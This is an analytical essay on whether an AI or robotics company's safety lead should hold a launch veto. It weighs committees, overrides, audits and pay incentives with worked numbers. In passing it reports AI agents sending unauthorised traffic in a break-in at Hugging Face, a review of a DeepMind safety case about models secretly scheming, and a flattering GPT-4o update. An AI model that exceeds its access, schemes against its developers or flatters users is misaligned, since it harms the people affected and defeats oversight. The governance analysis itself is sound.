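Compared with leaving the decision to product staff, requiring the safety lead's signature holds back 8.55 more safe releases and stops 2.4 more unsafe ones. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if one unsafe release costs more than about 3.6 wrongly held launches (8.55 divided by 2.4). At the household-robot company, where a month's delay costs £1 million, that threshold is about £3.6 million, and the recall alone would cost £5 million.

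Requiring the safety lead's signature is harder to justify when unsafe candidates are rare. If only one candidate in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to do as much harm as about 39 wrongly held launches for the requirement to be worthwhile. The robot company might therefore skip the signature for new wording in its app, but not for a change to how the arm moves.

A chief executive who can't tell good refusals from bad ones and overrides half of them gives up half the protection to avoid half the delays. An appeal to a second reviewer works much better in the example because that reviewer judges the case independently and as accurately as the first. In practice, a reviewer who hears the appeal two days before the launch event may be less independent.

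The gain disappears if the safety lead copies the product staff's decisions, because the lead then approves every launch they approve. Copying them half the time has the same effect as letting the chief executive override half the lead's refusals. The copying needn't be deliberate, because two people who read the same summary of the same tests tend to make the same mistakes.

### Who has the information?

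A safety lead can disagree usefully with the product team only if the lead has evidence missing from the team's launch plan. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that without such evidence, the product team has the real authority even if the lead has a veto.

The right to decide also gives its holder a reason to learn more. In the model, a subordinate gains b if the company picks his favourite project and only βb if it picks his boss's favourite. He investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals the expected gain from it. That gain is (1 − E)b if his boss, who is informed with probability E, can overrule him, and (1 − βE)b if she can't. Suppose E is 0.5, β is 0.4, and the effort needed to learn the facts with probability e reduces his payoff by be²/2. He then learns them 50% of the time if she can overrule him and 80% of the time if she can't.

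A safety lead who expects the chief executive to ignore a refusal to approve a launch has less reason to spend another week testing the robot's arm. But Aghion and Tirole found that a boss who hands a decision to a subordinate makes less effort to inform herself about it, so a chief executive whose safety lead has a veto may stop reading the test results.

The safety lead therefore needs enough time to test the product. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that review under pressure can become "confirmation rather than scrutiny" and recommends a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't claim that checking should take as long as building, but a widening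 gap would be a warning sign that a company was starting on the next model before it had understood the problems with the last.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how slow that understanding can be. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A safety lead who had a veto in June would therefore have had little reason to use it.

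A safety lead also needs enough staff to review launches. Aghion and Tirole found that a boss with too many subordinates loses real authority because she can't study all their proposals. A safety lead with two testers and ten launches a month will probably approve most of what the product team sends.

The lead also needs to see raw test results, not only the product team's slides, and to be able to run new tests. Wider access makes leaks more likely, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note about auditors in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They suggest tiered access and secure rooms where reviewers can examine sensitive material, which could work for safety staff too.

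### One person or a committee?

A committee can catch mistakes that one person would miss. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many votes a committee should require. If each of n members independently approves a product with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve it is

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Suppose five reviewers, each as accurate as the safety lead in the example, judge all 100 candidates.

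| Votes needed to launch | Safe releases (of 90) | Unsafe releases (of 10) | Best rule if an unsafe release costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 89.2 | 0.58 | 0.4 to 13 wrongly held launches |
| 4 of 5 | 82.7 | 0.07 | 13 to 461 |
| 5 of 5 | 53.1 | 0.003 | More than 461 |

Even a simple majority of these reviewers would release more safe products, and slightly fewer unsafe ones, than the product staff and safety lead together. Requiring unanimous approval would hold back about 37 of the 90 safe products, so it makes sense only for extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

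Real committees are unlikely to do this well. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members share aims and judge separately. But a launch committee usually includes people who want the launch, and its members may all read the same report. Committees also take up more people's time. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate can sometimes play several bosses off against each other. For example, a head of product might tell the legal director that engineering is satisfied, and tell engineering the same about legal.

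Responsibility is also easier to avoid in a group. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person behind each decision, "not a committee, function, or title". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* seems to value both named decision-makers and committees. It gave one policy 75% for go/no-go rules that had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but zero on risk committees because the policy lacked a regular one made up of managers. A company could combine the two by having several reviewers record their views separately before they meet, then requiring one named safety lead to sign the decision.

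### Veto or documented override?

External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case made one of the clearest arguments for a veto. DeepMind had argued that its models weren't capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that good test results can't show that a company will maintain oversight once money is at stake. The reviewers saw no defence against commercial pressure without "defined escalation and veto authority".

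*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to override a safety hold. It bases this on the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. In all three, people had raised concerns through the proper channels, and their superiors had overruled them through the proper process.

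That recommendation still lets the board overrule the safety lead. Someone should probably have that power, because a safety lead may know how often a robot's arm fails but not how many elderly customers would fall at home without the robot's help. NASA's Administrator used such a power in 2006. The main danger is that the chief executive will override an objection for the same reason the product team ignored it.

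A written override limits this danger only if it is written before the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary without the objectors' names, to protect junior staff. Barkett and colleagues would also require a written answer to each objection. A chief executive who has to explain in writing why three failures in 200 trials are acceptable may realize that she has no good explanation.

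But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a record "can change nothing, the name is decoration". Somebody with power over the chief executive has to read the record. A company could send every proposed override to the board, and make the launch wait for the board's consent if the harm would be severe or irreversible. A documented override by the chief executive might be enough for a hosted chatbot with an annoying fault, but not for publishing a model's weights.

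An outside body could hold the veto instead. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that a company can agree by contract to follow an external board's decisions. The contract might let the company's directors override the board only by the same voting majority. If the company ignored a binding decision, though, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

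An ethics board that only advises is easier to bypass. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

### Hold or release by default?

Whether a launch goes ahead by default can matter as much as the number of votes required. If four of the five reviewers must vote to approve a launch, on average 0.07 of the 10 unsafe products get through. If four must vote to stop one, 2.6 get through, although almost no safe products are held back. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that a high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction, which means the product is released when launches go ahead by default.

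Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof in AI development has already shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA before Challenger. They blame competition and past success, because each model that causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next. They propose requiring new evidence of safety for each generation of models, which would mean holding a launch until someone produces that evidence.

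Requiring the safety lead's approval before every launch can delay launches needlessly when the lead is ill or overworked. To limit these delays, a company can appoint a deputy and set a deadline for each decision. If the deadline passes, the case should go to someone more senior, because treating silence as approval would let a product launch without a safety decision.

Urgent repairs also need an exception. When a robot already in people's homes has a dangerous fault, a rule that delays the software fix leaves those people at risk. The safety lead could approve the fix for a few robots first, or tell owners to switch their robots off until the tests are complete.

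### Fixed criteria or judgement?

Criteria set in advance, like Waymo's targets, make it harder to excuse a bad result. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that such criteria also give people an incentive to produce low estimates. If the robot company allows one injury per 10,000 robots a year, an engineer whose first estimate is 1.2 may look for assumptions that bring it down to 0.9.

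Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that rules shift discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger rather than removing it. The product team should therefore not control the measurement. An independent reviewer could fix the test conditions in advance and keep the original logs, so that nobody can quietly leave out the trials in which the arm failed.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They describe a common arrangement with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, the company must reduce the risk until the burden of further safeguards would far outweigh their benefit. Critics call the standard for this middle range vague and say it can lead to harmful caution, but it leaves room for judgement where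 the evidence is unclear.

A company could stop any launch that fails a fixed test and still let the safety lead refuse one that passes every test. This would have given more weight to the testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. To keep the lead from inventing new demands indefinitely, the company could require the lead to state, with each refusal, what evidence would change their mind.

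### Should the safety lead report to the chief executive or the board?

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the idea to AI companies. Researchers and product managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks they create. A risk team in the second line helps and challenges them. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, form the third line and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

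Schuett proposes that the chief risk officer, who leads the second line, report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This seems sensible for a safety lead too. Working with the chief executive gives the lead early information and influence over everyday decisions, while access to the board lets the lead bypass a chief executive who is pushing for the launch.

A safety lead who can refuse a launch only partly fits the second line, because they make decisions as well as challenge other people's. Someone else therefore has to check whether the lead approves or refuses too many launches. Internal auditors could do this by examining a sample of approvals, refusals and overrides each quarter.

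The evidence for the three lines model is thin. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that second-line staff are often too close to the people chasing profits, or lack the expertise to challenge them. Some also worry that the model creates a false sense of security, because staff in each line may assume that another line has caught the problem.

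The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better and comes mostly from fraud prevention and companies' internal controls. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results and question convenient interpretations. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could also report directly to the board, without going through the chief executive.

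He acknowledges that auditors can add weeks or months to a release, that senior managers may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also cite an estimate that major AI models came out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would review most launches only after they happened. Checking whether the company followed its release gates and override rules is cheaper than retesting each model and interferes less with the launch.

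### What should the safety lead's pay depend on?

A bonus for launching on time could make the safety lead judge launches as a head of product would. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who gets a large enough share of the profits always recommends what the boss prefers. That suits a boss who wants a profitable project, but in the launch example the safety lead would no longer be independent of the product staff.

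Suppose the robot company pays its safety lead a £50,000 bonus if the product ships this quarter. Refusing on Wednesday would cost the lead the bonus, and the people spared injury would never know. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision should not depend on it going ahead. The company shouldn't pay for refusals either, because that would reward the lead for finding fault with safe products.

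A fixed salary avoids both problems. The board could also base a bonus on how thoroughly the lead investigated, whatever the decision. Shares are harder to deal with because a successful launch may raise their price. Making the lead wait several years to sell them would at least allow time for a dangerous fault to appear. Safety leads should still be paid well, since pay was part of what distinguished influential risk officers in the bank studies.

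### The case against a veto

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the safety lead will be too cautious. People will ask why the lead approved a robot that broke a child's arm, but they may not connect an elderly man's fall with the lead's decision to delay a robot that would have prevented it. Suppose this pressure makes the safety lead in the worked example stricter, and they pass only 60% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. The company would stop another 0.3 unsafe releases but hold back 25.65 more safe ones, or about 86 for each additional unsafe release it stopped.

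Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare it to a surgeon keeping their patients' death rate down by refusing the sickest. They propose judging the lead on whether they considered the evidence properly, not on whether the launch turned out well. A lead with a good written reason for approving the robot should be able to defend the decision even after an injury. The company could also require the lead to estimate the harm caused by waiting whenever they refuse a launch. This should help, though a journalist writing about the injured child may still blame the lead, even if the decision was well documented.

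Another objection is that engineers will take less care if one officer gets the blame. The bank study that found more complex derivatives after banks appointed a chief risk officer offered a similar explanation for the increase. In the example, if the product staff stopped checking altogether and less careful engineers produced more than 15 unsafe candidates instead of 10, the company would release more unsafe products than if it had no safety lead.

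The company can reduce the risk that engineers rely too much on the safety lead by still requiring product staff to sign off on a launch and holding them responsible for what they sign. Under the three lines model, the people who build the product remain responsible for its risks. Auditors could also track how many faults the safety lead finds that the engineers should have caught. If that number rises, the engineers may be relying on the lead too much.

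A chief executive who dislikes refusals can also appoint a safety lead who never refuses. The company would then look safer to customers and regulators without being any safer. Choosing a compliant person is easier than firing a stubborn one, and outsiders are less likely to notice. This is hard to prevent completely, because even if the board makes the appointment, it may share the chief executive's wishes.

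Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for a power to stop launches that the company has used or tested under independent observation. They point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An auditor could test a safety lead by submitting an old release with a known fault, without revealing that it was a test. The result would be better evidence than a count of refusals, which a company could inflate by stopping launches it had already decided to abandon. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, since a good safety lead may get a fault fixed without refusing a launch.

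Finally, a careful company may lose customers, staff and influence over industry standards to less careful rivals, while the public gets an equally dangerous product from one of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a single AI company that paused could lose its place among the leaders while "the world is no safer". A veto inside one company doesn't solve this problem, which is a good argument for rules that bind every company.

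But the objection applies less to some products than others. If the robot company fixes its arm, its own customers are safer whatever its competitors do. Holding back an AI model that can write cyberattacks achieves less if a rival releases a similar one next week, though it still keeps one more tool away from attackers and gives defenders a little longer to prepare. Rushing also has commercial risks. Schuett notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

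A company that fears falling behind could start by publishing who can stop a launch, who can overrule them, and how often each power has been used. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour this as a first step because it reveals little about the technology and doesn't require anyone to slow down.
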